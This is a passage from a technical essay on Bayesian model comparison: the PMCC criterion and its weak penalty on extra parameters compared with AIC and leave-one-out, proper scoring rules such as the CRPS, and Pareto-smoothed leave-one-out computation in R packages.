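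Transforming a predictor leaves the scores comparable, because the response stays the same. Laud and Ibrahim tried powers of temperature in the vapor pressure regression. Their square-root score fell from 3.713 for temperature itself to 0.554 for its reciprocal and 0.160 for the best power, −1.325.

### Censored and missing observations

For a censored observation, the fit term uses values simulated within the known range. The analyst can simulate one value for each parameter draw. Many fitting programs already do this while they draw the parameters, so the analyst can reuse those values.

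The estimator that Ibrahim and colleagues give follows this procedure and is preferable to their printed definition of the criterion. That definition integrates over the known range without dividing by the probability that the model gives to that range. Read literally, it would make the criterion smaller for a model that gave the observed ranges low probability, and so favor a bad model.

Because a missing observation has no known range, a simulated stand-in would add to both terms without measuring fit. It therefore makes sense to leave the observation out of both sums and to use the same observations for every model. Some software fills in missing values instead. The introduction to the R package bmstdr on R-universe warns that one of its space-time models replaces every missing response with the average of the available ones. If the filled-in values enter the criterion, it partly measures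 how well the model predicts that average.

### What current software reports

Several R packages for spatial data compute the criterion, and the manuals that state a formula give the version with equal weights, G + P. In *Model fit diagnostics*, the help page for the package spNNGP, Finley and Banerjee define it this way and call it GPD. The package simulates replicates, and it reports the criterion only for normal data. According to the help page, simulating replicates can take a long time for one class of model when the data set is large. The package spCP reports the same sum under the name "d-infinity", according to R Documentation's *diagnostics {spCP}*.

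In spBayes, the function spDiag returns G, P and their sum, labelled GP. By default it uses every draw in the fitted object, so the user has to drop the early ones. It also returns a score called GRS. Higher values of GRS are better, because the formula the manual cites is minus the squared error divided by the predictive variance, minus the logarithm of that variance. The manual's example code incorrectly describes lower values as better.

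spTimer reports the criterion automatically after each fit, under the name PMCC. Its entry on RDocumentation cites Gelfand and Ghosh and says that the output includes both the goodness of fit and the penalty, but gives no value for k. Because the package returns the two parts separately, a user can check that they add up to the reported total and can also compute D_k for any other k.

The package bmstdr fits models through spTimer, spBayes and several other packages. If the user sets mchoice to true, it returns the PMCC along with DIC and WAIC, two criteria based on the likelihood of the observed data. *Bayesian Modeling of Spatio-Temporal Data with R* (Sahu, Lee and Bakar, 2023) notes that not all model fits return all three.

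Both spTimer and bmstdr can take the square root or logarithm of the response before fitting. The bmstdr introduction states that the package computes its model choice statistics on the transformed scale but its scores for held-out data on the original scale. PMCC values from a model fitted with the square root and one fitted without it are therefore in different units. spTimer's fitted values are also on the transformed scale unless the user asks for the original one, according to Bakar and Sahu (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Bayesian Modelling*. To compare such models, the user has to convert the replicates to the same scale and compute the criterion by hand.

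### Cost

The criterion needs only one fit per model. Computing it from the draws takes a few arithmetic operations per observation and draw, which is usually much faster than the fit. The bmstdr introduction includes a spatial model of average ozone at the 28 New York sites that takes about 20 minutes to fit with Stan, a general program for posterior sampling. Computing the PMCC adds almost no time. Four-fold cross-validation would need four more fits, or about 80 minutes. Leaving out each site in turn would need 28 more, or about nine hours, unless the analyst used a shortcut to avoid refitting.

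This advantage disappears if the analyst also wants to judge whether a difference in scores is large. The method of Ibrahim and colleagues refits the models to every simulated data set. In 2001, computing the criterion and its calibration for samples of 100 to 500 observations took them one to five hours on a standard workstation.

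## How strongly the criterion penalises extra parameters

Every predictor added to a regression lowers the fit term G, even if it is unrelated to the response. The variance term P has to offset this decrease. In the normal linear model with vague priors, both terms have exact formulas, so we can calculate how strong the evidence for a predictor must be before adding it lowers the criterion.

Suppose a linear regression has n observations and p coefficients, counting the intercept. Its residual sum of squares, RSS, is the sum of the squared differences between the observations and the least-squares fitted values. With a flat prior on the coefficients, the predictive means equal those fitted values, so the squared-error term G equals RSS.

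### When the noise variance is known

Suppose the analyst knows the noise variance σ². The predictive variance for observation i is then σ²(1 + hᵢ), where hᵢ is the leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the observation pulls its own fitted value. Leverages always add up to p, so P = σ²(n + p) and

D_k = k/(k + 1) × RSS + σ²(n + p).

Each extra coefficient adds a penalty of exactly σ². If the new predictor is useless (its true coefficient is zero), RSS falls by σ² times a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom, which is the square of a standard normal draw. The larger model scores better when that variable exceeds (k + 1)/k. For the PMCC this threshold is 1, and a useless predictor passes it about 32% of the time. For k = 1 the threshold is 2 and the figure is 16%. As k approaches zero the threshold grows without limit, so the criterion eventually rejects every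 extra predictor, useful or not.

A chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom averages 1, so under the PMCC a useless predictor lowers G, on average, by as much as it raises P. For any regression that contains the true one, G averages (n − p)σ² and P is (n + p)σ². The p cancels, so the expected PMCC is 2nσ² however many useless predictors the regression includes. Adding twenty would leave the expected PMCC unchanged but raise the expected squared error on a replicate by 20σ².

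### When the noise variance is estimated

Usually the analyst has to estimate σ². With the usual noninformative prior, P is RSS × (n + p)/(n − p − 2), and

D_k = RSS × [k/(k + 1) + (n + p)/(n − p − 2)].

Two nested regressions can be compared using n times the log of the criterion. On this scale, each added coefficient raises the bracket's contribution by about 2(k + 1)/(2k + 1), which is 1 for the PMCC, 4/3 for k = 1 and 2 for k = 0. Adding a predictor lowers the criterion only if n times the log of the residual sum of squares falls by more than this amount. For a useless predictor, that fall is roughly chi-squared with one degree of freedom when n is large.

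Akaike's information criterion (AIC) adds 2p to n log RSS, so its threshold is 2. Leave-one-out squared error has the same threshold in large samples. The PMCC's threshold is 1, midway between 0 for the fit term alone and 2 for cross-validation. Vehtari and Ojanen credit this "halfway" result to a 1994 paper by Ibrahim and Laud, and find it natural in a criterion that adds two kinds of estimate.

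When n is large, G and P are both close to nσ², so the threshold of a weighted sum of the two is the weighted average of their thresholds. G has threshold 0 and weight k/(k + 1), and P has threshold 2 and weight 1, so the average is 2(k + 1)/(2k + 1).

P alone gives a penalty of 2 per parameter because it is close to a sound estimate of out-of-sample error. RSS/(n − p) is an unbiased estimate of σ², and the expected squared error on a replicate data set is (n + p)σ², so RSS × (n + p)/(n − p) estimates that error. Dividing this estimate by n gives Akaike's final prediction error, a criterion older than AIC. P is the undivided estimate with n − p − 2 in place of n − p. G underestimates out-of-sample error, so adding it weakens the penalty.

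When the variance is known, k = 1 gives the same penalty as AIC, and reducing k can make the penalty as strong as the analyst likes. When the variance is estimated, k = 1 gives a penalty of only 4/3 per parameter, and no value of k gives more than about 2 in large samples. The variance is usually unknown, so an analyst who sets k = 1 to match AIC will usually get a weaker penalty.

Adding one predictor to a regression with p coefficients lowers the PMCC exactly when the square of the predictor's t statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) exceeds (n − p − 1)/(n − p − 3), which is just above 1 unless n is close to p. Adjusted R², a standard measure of fit, rises when the squared t statistic exceeds 1, so the two criteria choose nearly the same regressions. Laud and Ibrahim likewise describe their criterion, under vague priors, as similar to the root mean square.

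### A case where the rules disagree

Suppose a regression with three coefficients has an RSS of 100 on 100 observations, and adding a fourth coefficient reduces it to 98.5. The new predictor has a t statistic of 1.21, and n times the log of the ratio of the two RSS values is 1.51. This is above the PMCC's threshold but below AIC's, so the PMCC favours adding the predictor and AIC does not.

| Criterion | p = 3 | p = 4 | Better score |
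|---|---|---|---|
| PMCC | 208.4 | 207.5 | larger model |
| D_1 | 158.4 | 158.2 | larger model |
| P alone | 108.4 | 109.0 | smaller model |
| n × RSS/(n − p)² | 1.063 | 1.069 | smaller model |
| Leave-one-out version of G + P | 214.8 | 216.1 | smaller model |

The fourth row is generalized cross-validation, which equals the mean leave-one-out squared error when every observation has the same leverage. The last row also relies on equal leverage. Its large-sample threshold in this model is 2, so leaving the observation out restores the missing half of the penalty.

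The ranking under D_k switches at k of about 0.59, and the larger model is ahead at every larger k.

### Comparison with other criteria

Laud and Ibrahim worked out the penalty themselves in 1995. They write the comparison of two nested models as the likelihood-ratio statistic (for these regressions, n times the log of the ratio of residual sums of squares) minus a for each extra coefficient. The larger model is ahead if the result is positive. For their criterion, when the models have p and p′ coefficients,

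a = n/(p′ − p) × log[(n − p − 2)/(n − p′ − 2)].

In the example this gives 100 × log(95/94) = 1.06. This value is above 1 for every n and approaches 1 as n grows, which agrees with the threshold above. Other criteria have the same form, and a determines the large-sample chance of admitting one useless predictor.

| Criterion | a in large samples | Chance of admitting a useless predictor |
|---|---|---|
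| Fit term alone | 0 | 100% |
| Laud and Ibrahim's M | 0.69 | 41% |
| PMCC | 1 | 32% |
| D_1, variance estimated | 1.33 | 25% |
| Local Bayes factor of Smith and Spiegelhalter | 1.5 | 22% |
| P alone, AIC, leave-one-out | 2 | 16% |
| BIC with n = 100 | 4.61 | 3% |

BIC, Schwarz's criterion, adds a penalty of log n for each coefficient. M, the criterion based on the joint predictive density of the replicate, penalises extra parameters even less than the PMCC does. Laud and Ibrahim cite Smith and Spiegelhalter's view that a penalty of at least 1 per parameter is enough to favour smaller models. This is barely true for the PMCC, because adding a useless predictor also improves the fit by 1 on average.

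The cement data have only thirteen observations, so the PMCC's threshold for adding a parameter differs from its large-sample value. The likelihood-ratio statistic for adding ingredient 4 to a regression on ingredients 1 and 2 is 2.44, calculated from the AIC values that Laud and Ibrahim report. The PMCC with vague priors requires a statistic above 13 × log(8/7) = 1.74, AIC requires 2 and BIC requires 2.56, so the PMCC and AIC include ingredient 4 but BIC does not. Adding ingredient 3 as well raises the statistic by only 0.03, so all three criteria reject it.

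A threshold of 1.74 is less strict than it sounds, because the statistic tends to be high with so few observations. A useless fifth coefficient has to pass 2.00 and would still enter the model about 28% of the time.

### Do informative priors help?

Laud and Ibrahim argue that informative priors protect against overfitting better than vague ones. Their prior starts from a guess at the thirteen responses, and the more weight the analyst gives the guess, the more the criterion favors smaller models. They claim that a prior on the noise variance helps in a similar way if it is not too diffuse.

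Their own cement example shows that this benefit is not automatic. With their informative prior, the regression on all four ingredients scores 11.63, which is better than the 11.84 for the regression on ingredients 1 and 2. With vague priors, the two-ingredient regression is better, scoring about 5% lower. This is because the divisor n − p − 2 falls from 8 to 6 between the two regressions, which inflates the larger model's predictive variance by a third. Their prior on the noise variance counts for about 25 extra observations and makes the divisor 36 for both models. This removes a penalty that, in a sample of thirteen, accounted for much of the larger model's disadvantage.

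### What the weaker penalty costs

Including a useless predictor makes predictions worse, and selection makes the harm greater than it looks because it admits the useless predictors with the largest estimated coefficients. With σ² known and predictors uncorrelated, a useless predictor that enters with a chi-squared value of 3 adds 3σ² to the total squared error on a replicate. Averaged over all outcomes, including those where the predictor stays out, each useless candidate adds 0.80σ² under the PMCC and 0.57σ² with a threshold of 2. Without selection, each would add σ², so the PMCC avoids only a fifth of the added error.

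With 100 observations and twenty useless candidate predictors, the PMCC admits about six on average, which adds 16σ² to an unavoidable error of 100σ². A threshold of 2 admits about three and adds 11σ².

The comparison reverses in favour of the PMCC when the candidates have real but modest effects. Take a predictor whose omission would add 4σ² to the error, so that its t statistic is typically around 2. Averaged over the times it is left out and the times it enters with an imprecise coefficient, the added error is 1.24σ² under the PMCC and 1.64σ² with a threshold of 2. For a weaker predictor, whose omission would add σ², the averages are 1.11σ² and 1.20σ².

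Whether the PMCC's lenient penalty is a fault therefore depends on the candidates. A threshold of 1 may well give better forecasts than AIC if the analyst has picked a handful of predictors because each has a plausible effect, but it will give worse ones if the candidates are a long list gathered in the hope that some will work.

Neither threshold grows with n, so more data does not stop either criterion from selecting useless predictors. *I am the supercargo* (2018), a post on a statistics blog, makes this point about the leave-one-out log score. It takes data from a normal distribution with variance 1 and compares a model with a constant mean to one that adds a covariate of pure noise. As n grows, the two models' predictions for a single new observation converge, so leave-one-out cannot separate them, while the Bayes factor increasingly favours the simpler one. By the thresholds above,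 leave-one-out still chooses the larger model about 16% of the time, and the PMCC about 32%, however large the sample.

How much this matters depends on the aim. Vehtari and Ojanen call a procedure consistent if it finds the true model as n grows, and they consider consistency less important than good prediction when the aim is to forecast. Neither method suits an analyst who wants to know whether a covariate has any effect.

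### Which weights favor the true model?

Ibrahim and colleagues ask which values of ν, their name for k/(k + 1), give the true model the better score on average. Their theorems assume that σ² is known. In the simplest version, the covariates are orthogonal, each covariate's squared values sum to 1, and each coefficient has a normal prior with mean zero and variance σ₀²σ². They average over data sets generated with coefficients drawn from that prior.

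The prior shrinks each estimated coefficient by a factor s = σ₀²/(1 + σ₀²). A useless predictor then adds sσ² to P and lowers G by s(2 − s)σ² on average. The model without it comes out ahead if ν(2 − s) is less than 1, which is the same as

ν < (1 + σ₀²)/(2 + σ₀²).

If the candidate instead lacks a predictor that belongs in the model, a similar calculation shows that the true model has the lower average score when ν > 1/(2 + σ₀²). This result and the previous one make up Theorem 4. Theorem 5 combines them to show that when ν lies between the two limits, the true model has a lower average score than any rival, even if neither model contains the other.

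The range of ν runs from 1/3 to 2/3 when σ₀² = 1, and from 0.1 to 0.9 when σ₀² = 8. As the prior becomes vaguer, the range widens towards the interval from 0 to 1. The value ν = 1/2 lies inside the range for every prior.

Theorem 6 covers the PMCC (ν = 1) and now allows arbitrary covariates and any diagonal prior variance matrix. If the prior means are zero and the candidate contains the true model plus some useless predictors, the candidate has a *lower* expected score than the true model. With nonzero prior means, either model can have the lower expected score. In the orthogonal case, the larger model's advantage is s(1 − s)σ² for each useless predictor. This is at most σ²/4 and vanishes as the prior becomes vague, giving the exact tie found earlier.

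Theorem 5, which Ibrahim and colleagues call a very strong result, concerns averages, and the model with the better average score can still often have the worse score. With ν = 1/2 and a vague prior, a useless predictor raises the score by σ²/2 on average but is still selected 16% of the time.

The width of the range is also misleading. With a vague enough prior, the theorem holds even for ν = 0.01, where a predictor needs a t statistic above 10 to enter and the analyst would discard nearly every useful one. It still holds because a very vague prior generates enormous coefficients, which pass any threshold. For realistic coefficients, the theorem gives no reason to choose one value in the range over another.

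### The link to leave-one-out densities

The leave-one-out log score adds up the negative log density that the model gives to each observation when fitted to all the others. Bayesian papers often report it with the sign reversed, as the log pseudo-marginal likelihood, or LPML. With known σ² and a flat prior it has a closed form. Apart from a constant,

−2 × LPML = Σ eᵢ²/(σ²(1 − hᵢ)) − Σ log(1 − hᵢ),

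where eᵢ is the residual of observation i from the ordinary fit.

When the leverages are small, the first sum is RSS/σ² plus an amount that averages about p if the model is right, and the second part adds about p more, so the total is roughly RSS/σ² + 2p. Dividing D_k by σ²k/(k + 1) gives RSS/σ² + (n + p)(k + 1)/k. The two criteria therefore apply the same penalty per coefficient at k = 1, and the PMCC applies half that penalty.

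In *Bayesian Variable Selection and Computation for Generalized Linear Models with Conjugate Priors*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2008) make this kind of comparison for a family of informative priors, again with the noise variance known. They show that the criterion ranks regressions exactly as AIC or BIC does if the analyst tunes ν and the strength of the prior. The required ν is small, and at ν = 1 the criterion's penalty is always below those of AIC and BIC. In the flat-prior case above, matching AIC requires ν = 1/2, and matching BIC with 100 observations requires ν = 0.22, or k of about 0.28. The strength of the prior has little effect on the criterion's penalty but a large effect on the penalty in the marginal likelihood.

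They also conclude that the LPML penalizes model size less than AIC does, which conflicts with the figure of 2 that Laud and Ibrahim give for the leave-one-out method of Geisser and Eddy. The expansion behind this conclusion has a remainder term, which is assumed to be small and to vary little between models. The disagreement probably comes from that remainder. Each observation's share of the penalty is tiny when its leverage is small, but the shares add up to a total that grows with p.

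The earlier example supports a penalty of 2 per coefficient. With σ² = 1 and equal leverages, the closed form gives 106.1 for three coefficients and 106.7 for four, so the smaller model has the better log score. A penalty of 1 per coefficient would have favoured the larger model.

Chen and colleagues leave out the case of unknown variance because the algebra is harder. In that case, the thresholds for D_1 and leave-one-out no longer match, since the first falls to 4/3 while the second stays near 2.

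### Judging a gap between two scores

A criterion that penalises extra parameters only weakly will often score a large model slightly better than a smaller one, so the analyst needs a way to decide when a small difference matters. Ibrahim and colleagues simulate data sets from the best-scoring model, compute the difference between two models' scores on each data set, and call the distribution of these differences the calibration distribution. Ideally the data would come from the true model, but it is unknown, so they use the best-scoring model instead.

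The analyst needs to fit both models to the same simulated data, because with separate simulations the chance differences between data sets outweigh the difference between the models.

For the AIDS trial, the simulations used a prior built from an earlier trial of 823 patients, with its data given a little over 40% of their full weight. Based on the results, Ibrahim and colleagues dropped race from the four covariates (CD4 cell count, age, treatment and race) but did not reduce the model to CD4 count alone.

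The verdict depends on whether the 95% interval of the simulated gaps contains zero, not directly on the observed gaps, which are 0.07 without race and 0.52 with CD4 count alone. An interval above zero means that the small model would reliably score worse if the large one were true. It does not show how often the large model would score better by 0.52 if the small one were true, which is the more natural worry with a criterion that admits useless predictors so easily. Simulating from the small model as well would answer that, but would require a second round of fits.

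Comparing the observed gap with the interval can also expose a problem with the best model. In the breast cancer example, the best of three survival models had a constant treatment effect. A model that let the effect change over time scored 6.79 worse, but the interval for that gap was only 4.24 to 6.34. A third model, which also changed the prior on the underlying hazard, scored 33.09 worse, against an interval of 27.23 to 30.23. Both observed gaps are larger than the best model and its prior would normally produce, so the simulated data sets differ from the real one in some way that affects the scores. The paper uses the intervals only as evidence that the models differ from each other.

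Laud and Ibrahim's older calibration number is cruder but works with vague priors. Data cannot be simulated from an improper prior, so they fix the noise variance at its most probable value and simulate from the fitted model. For the vapor pressure data, the calibration number was 0.013. Using the reciprocal of temperature gave a score about 30 calibration numbers worse than the best power of temperature, −1.325. Rounding that power to −1.3 raised the score by only 0.005, so they accepted the rounded power and rejected the reciprocal.

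## Cross-validated proper scores and how they are computed

In large regressions, leave-one-out cross-validation penalises each coefficient about twice as heavily as the PMCC does, because it predicts each observation using only the others. To use it, an analyst needs a score for the predictions and a way to compute them in a reasonable time.

### What makes a score proper

A scoring rule S(F, y) gives a number to a forecast distribution F once the outcome y is known. Suppose y really comes from a distribution G, and write S(F, G) for the average score of the forecast F over outcomes drawn from G. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, takes smaller scores as better and calls the rule proper if

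S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for every F and G.

The rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when F = G. Under a proper score, a forecaster who believes G cannot improve the expected score by reporting a different distribution. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses the opposite sign, as does some software, so it is worth checking whether higher or lower reported scores are better.

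Squared error is proper but not strictly proper. If F has mean μ and G has mean m and variance s², the expected squared error is s² + (m − μ)². Any forecast with the right mean reaches the minimum, however wide or narrow it is. (Adding the predictive variance, as the PMCC does, does not repair this.)

Sums and averages of proper scores are also proper, even when each observation has its own distribution, so an analyst can add up the scores over a data set.

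### Three proper scores

Write f for the density of the forecast, F(x) for the probability it gives to values up to x, and μ and σ² for its mean and variance. The scores are

log score = −log f(y),

Dawid–Sebastiani score = (y − μ)²/σ² + log σ²,

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1{y ≤ x}]² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y ≤ x and 0 otherwise. When the forecast is a standard normal distribution, they respond to a surprising outcome very differently.

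| Outcome | Log score | Dawid–Sebastiani | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 13.42 | 25 | 4.44 |

The log score depends on the forecast only through its density at the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1979 proof by Bernardo that, under regularity conditions, the log score is essentially the only proper score with this property. It heavily penalizes a forecast when the outcome falls far in its tail, and the penalty is infinite when the forecast gave the outcome zero density.

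The log score also ignores how far the other values a forecast considers possible are from the outcome. Suppose the outcome is 4, and one forecast gives probability 0.1 to 4 and 0.9 to 3, while another gives 0.1 to 4 and 0.9 to 40. Both have a log score of 2.30, but their CRPS values are 0.81 and 29.16.

The CRPS is in the units of the data and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single value. It grows in proportion to an outlier's distance from the forecast, so one outlier affects the total less than it would under a score that grows with the square of that distance. Observations with large variances still count for more. A correct normal forecast has an average CRPS of 0.56σ, so an observation with a standard deviation of 10 adds, on average, ten times as much as one with a standard deviation of 1.

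The Dawid–Sebastiani score uses only the forecast's mean and variance, so a skewed forecast and a symmetric one with the same mean and variance get the same score. For normal forecasts, it equals twice the log score minus a constant, so the two scores rank models identically.

In Lindgren's simulated example, a score that includes the predictive variance separates two models more clearly than mean squared error does. He generated 20 observations whose noise grows with a covariate, fitted several models, and scored them on 2,000 new observations from a wider range of the covariate. A model that wrongly assumed constant noise had a mean squared error of 7.39, not much worse than the 6.99 of a model with the right form. Their Dawid–Sebastiani scores, for which lower is better, were 4.82 and 1.51. On the original 20 observations, the fitted model with the right form scored better than the true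 model that generated the data (0.94 against 1.00). Cross-validation is meant to remove this optimism, which comes from scoring a model on the data used to fit it.

Rounded data can make the log score misleading. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 forecasting competition in which entrants could improve their log scores by placing narrow spikes of density on the exact values the data could take. The CRPS does not have this problem, and it can also score forecasts that put positive probability on exactly zero, such as those for rainfall.

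In *Cross-validation FAQ*, Vehtari (2020) recommends the log score for choosing between models because it assesses the whole distribution, including the tails. He also recommends using a measure suited to the application, since the better of two models may still be useless in practice. An analyst who suspects a few recording errors has good reason to look at the CRPS too.

The log score makes it easy to compare models that use different scales for the response, because the analyst only has to convert the densities to a common scale. For the ozone reading of 49, the square-root model with mean 7 and variance 0.25 has density 0.798 on the square-root scale. Dividing by 2√49 = 14 gives a density of 0.057 on the raw scale and a log score of 2.86. The model of the raw values has a log score of 2.79, so the two scores are nearly the same for this observation.

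### Computing the scores from draws

To compute a log score, the analyst averages the density of the observation over the posterior draws and then takes minus the logarithm. The Dawid–Sebastiani score needs only the predictive mean and variance, which the PMCC uses as well. For the CRPS, Gneiting and Raftery give the identity

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first part is the average distance from the draws to the observation, and the second is half the average distance between two draws. Without the second part, the best forecast would be a single value.

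For draws of 2, 3, 3 and 4 and an observation of 4, the distances to the observation are 2, 1, 1 and 0, which average 1. The distances between the sixteen ordered pairs of draws, including each draw paired with itself, add up to 12 and average 0.75. The CRPS is 1 − 0.75/2 = 0.625. The integral gives the same answer, since F is 0.25 between 2 and 3 and 0.75 between 3 and 4, and 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625.

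Leaving out the pairs of a draw with itself would give 0.5. This version is unbiased for the CRPS of the distribution behind the draws, and with thousands of draws the two versions are nearly identical. The program can avoid forming every pair by sorting the R draws, multiplying the j-th smallest by 2j − R − 1, adding up the products and multiplying the sum by 2/R². Here that gives 2/16 × (−6 − 3 + 3 + 12) = 0.75 again.

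### K-fold cross-validation

K-fold cross-validation splits the observations at random into K blocks of about equal size and leaves out each block in turn. It works for any model and any score, and the usual choice of K = 10 requires ten extra fits.

Leaving a tenth of the data out of each fit usually makes predictions only slightly worse. In a regression with 100 observations and 10 coefficients, the expected squared error of a prediction is roughly 1.10σ² for the full fit, 1.11σ² with ten blocks and 1.20σ² with two. The total score also depends on how the data are randomly split into blocks.

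Leave-one-out avoids the random split and loses almost no data. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, write that it should also vary less than K-fold when the fitting method is stable and the score is smooth, as they are in Bayesian inference with these scores. Grouped data or time series may instead call for leaving out whole groups or future observations.

### Leave-one-out from a single fit

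Removing one observation from several hundred usually changes the posterior very little, so most of the work in n separate fits is repetition. Gelfand, Dey and Chang showed in 1992 how to reuse the draws from the full fit. When the observations are independent given the parameters, the full posterior is proportional to the posterior without observation i, multiplied by p(yᵢ | θ), the likelihood of that observation. Dividing by the likelihood takes the observation out again. Each draw θₛ therefore gets the weight

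wₛ = 1/p(yᵢ | θₛ),

and the estimated density of yᵢ, given all the other observations, is the weighted average

Σ wₛ p(yᵢ | θₛ) / Σ wₛ = R / Σ [1/p(yᵢ | θₛ)].

Suppose four draws give the left-out observation densities of 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01. The weights are the reciprocals of these densities, 5, 5, 10 and 100, so the estimate is 4/120 = 0.033. The unweighted average, which uses the observation twice, is 0.128. The last draw has 83% of the weight, so it largely determines the estimate.

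The method's weakness is that the weights can have infinite variance even in simple models, as Silva and Zanella (2022) point out in *Robust leave-one-out cross-validation for high-dimensional Bayesian models*. The error may then not shrink at the usual rate as the number of draws grows. In a normal regression with known noise variance, the weights have infinite variance when the leverage of the left-out observation is 0.5 or more.

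Pareto smoothing makes the weights more stable. It fits the largest weights, about 190 of them for 4,000 draws, with a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for the upper tail of a distribution. It then replaces those weights with smoothed values from the fitted curve, so a single extreme draw matters less.

The shape parameter of the fitted Pareto distribution, here called the tail index, also serves as a diagnostic because it measures how heavy the tail of the weights is. The weights have infinite variance when the index is above 0.5, and their mean does not exist when it is 1 or above. For the regression with known variance, the tail index theoretically equals the leverage. For the five instrument readings with the original prior, it is 0.17 (the posterior variance divided by the noise variance), so the weights cause no problems.

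*Efficient Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation and WAIC for Bayesian Models* (Vehtari, Gabry and colleagues, 2026), the manual for the R package loo, treats the estimate for an observation as reliable if its tail index is below both 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀(R), where R is the number of draws. The limit is 0.5 with 100 draws, 0.67 with 1,000 and 0.7 from about 2,200 upwards. According to the package's change log on CRAN, R's software archive, the limit stops rising at 0.7 because bias dominates the error when the tail index is higher, however many draws there are.

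A high tail index means leaving out the observation changes the posterior substantially. The cause may be an outlier, a badly specified model, or a correct model with many parameters and few observations per parameter. The simplest remedy is to refit the model without each flagged observation and keep the weighted estimates for the rest.

Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, tested these methods on 37 combinations of models and data sets, running each method up to 100 times per combination. They conclude that Pareto smoothing can be trusted only when every tail index is below 0.7. Silva and Zanella's alternative, which samples from a mixture of all the leave-one-out posteriors, was accurate in more of the experiments but requires one additional run of the sampler. Each of its weights is at most 1, but Vehtari and Bockting warn that the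 sampler can perform poorly when the mixture has several separate peaks.

Refitting can also be inaccurate. When an observation lies far in the tail of its predictive distribution, only a few draws give it an appreciable density. Most runs miss those draws, so the log score comes out too high. For two models that were too narrow for their data, refitting overstated the total log score by 17 and 78. Pareto-smoothed weights tend to make the score too low, so the model looks too good. Vehtari and Bockting therefore propose estimating the error of the total from the draws and trusting the total only if that estimate is below 1.

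### The CRPS and WAIC from the same fit

The weights apply to any quantity that the analyst computes from the draws. For the CRPS, the program simulates a value xₛ from each parameter draw and uses weighted averages in the earlier identity. With weights scaled to add up to 1,

leave-one-out CRPS = Σ wₛ |xₛ − yᵢ| − ½ Σ Σ wₛ wₜ |xₛ − xₜ|.

Suppose the observation is 4 and the draws 2, 3, 3 and 4 have weights 0.4, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.1, so the draw farthest from the observation has the most weight. The weighted average distance is 1.3 from the draws to the observation and 0.66 between draws. The continuous ranked probability score is therefore 1.3 − 0.66/2 = 0.97, compared with 0.625 without the weights. The weighted leave-one-out mean is 2.7 and the variance is 0.41, which raises the Dawid–Sebastiani score from 1.31 to 3.23.

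The loo package computes the CRPS this way from two sets of simulated values, shuffling one of them because values simulated from the same parameter draw are not independent. It reverses the sign, so larger values are better.

WAIC, the widely applicable information criterion, approximates the leave-one-out log score without weights. For each observation, it takes the in-sample log score and adds a penalty equal to the variance of log p(yᵢ | θₛ) across the draws. For the instrument reading of 14, the in-sample log score is 3.00 and the variance is 0.52, so WAIC gives 3.53, while the exact leave-one-out score is 3.54. Software often multiplies both totals by 2. WAIC and the exact score agree in large samples, but Vehtari and colleagues recommend Pareto-smoothed leave-one-out because its diagnostics are better.

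### Comparing two models

Observations that are hard for one model to predict are usually hard for the other, so the analyst should compare the models observation by observation. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two models' scores for observation i. The estimated difference in performance is the sum of the dᵢ, and its standard error is √n times the standard deviation of the dᵢ.

For the instrument readings, the model with an unknown mean and its rival with the mean fixed at 8 have these leave-one-out log scores:

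| Reading | Unknown mean | Mean fixed at 8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.04 | 1.74 | −0.30 |
| 12 | 2.04 | 3.61 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 1.74 | 2.11 | 0.37 |
| 14 | 3.54 | 6.11 | 2.57 |
| 10 | 1.74 | 2.11 | 0.37 |
| Total | 11.10 | 15.69 | 4.58 |

The difference of 4.58 has a standard error of 2.56. Treating the two totals as independent would give 4.39, which is too large because the two models' scores are correlated, with both models predicting the reading of 14 worst. If the error in the difference is normally distributed, the probability that the fixed-mean model predicts worse is 0.96. The loo package has printed this probability since version 2.10.0.

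### When the standard error misleads

The standard error formula treats the dᵢ as independent, but each observation helps to predict all the others. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, cite Bengio and Grandvalet's proof that the variance has no generally unbiased estimator. They find that the usual standard error is least reliable when the data set is small, when the two models make similar predictions, or when the data contain outliers that the models do not allow for.

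With small data sets, the standard error is usually too small. Vehtari and colleagues flag any comparison with fewer than 100 observations and suggest doubling the standard error as a rough correction. For the five readings, doubling it lowers the probability from 0.96 to 0.81.

Vehtari and Bockting (2025), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison*, apply the correction to data on the energy content of milk in 17 primate species. A regression on brain composition and body mass beat three smaller models by 3.1 to 3.7 in cross-validated score, with probabilities of predicting better between 0.95 and 1. Doubling the standard errors reduced these probabilities to between 0.80 and 0.92, and Vehtari and Bockting concluded that the models did not differ practically. Yet the 95% posterior intervals for both coefficients in the largest model excluded zero. A coefficient can be clearly nonzero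 and still improve predictions too little for cross-validation to detect with so few observations.

When two models predict almost alike, the errors in the estimated difference are skewed. Sivula and colleagues simulated 2,000 data sets of 128 observations and compared nested regressions. When the models were similar, the estimated difference tended to be low where the true difference was high. In some settings this skewness persists however large the sample becomes. In a forum thread, *New loo package CRAN release v.2.10.0*, a user reports that two versions of a model made essentially identical predictions, yet the probability that one was worse came out as 1. A tiny difference can produce this result if it is consistent across observations, because its standard error is then even smaller.

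Vehtari currently advises looking at the size of the difference between two models' total log scores before its standard error. If the difference is less than 4, he regards the models as having very similar predictive performance. A difference of 4 means that one model gave the left-out observations a combined density about 55 times as high as the other. Above 4, he compares the difference with its standard error, which he considers quite reliable if there are more than 100 observations and neither model is badly misspecified.

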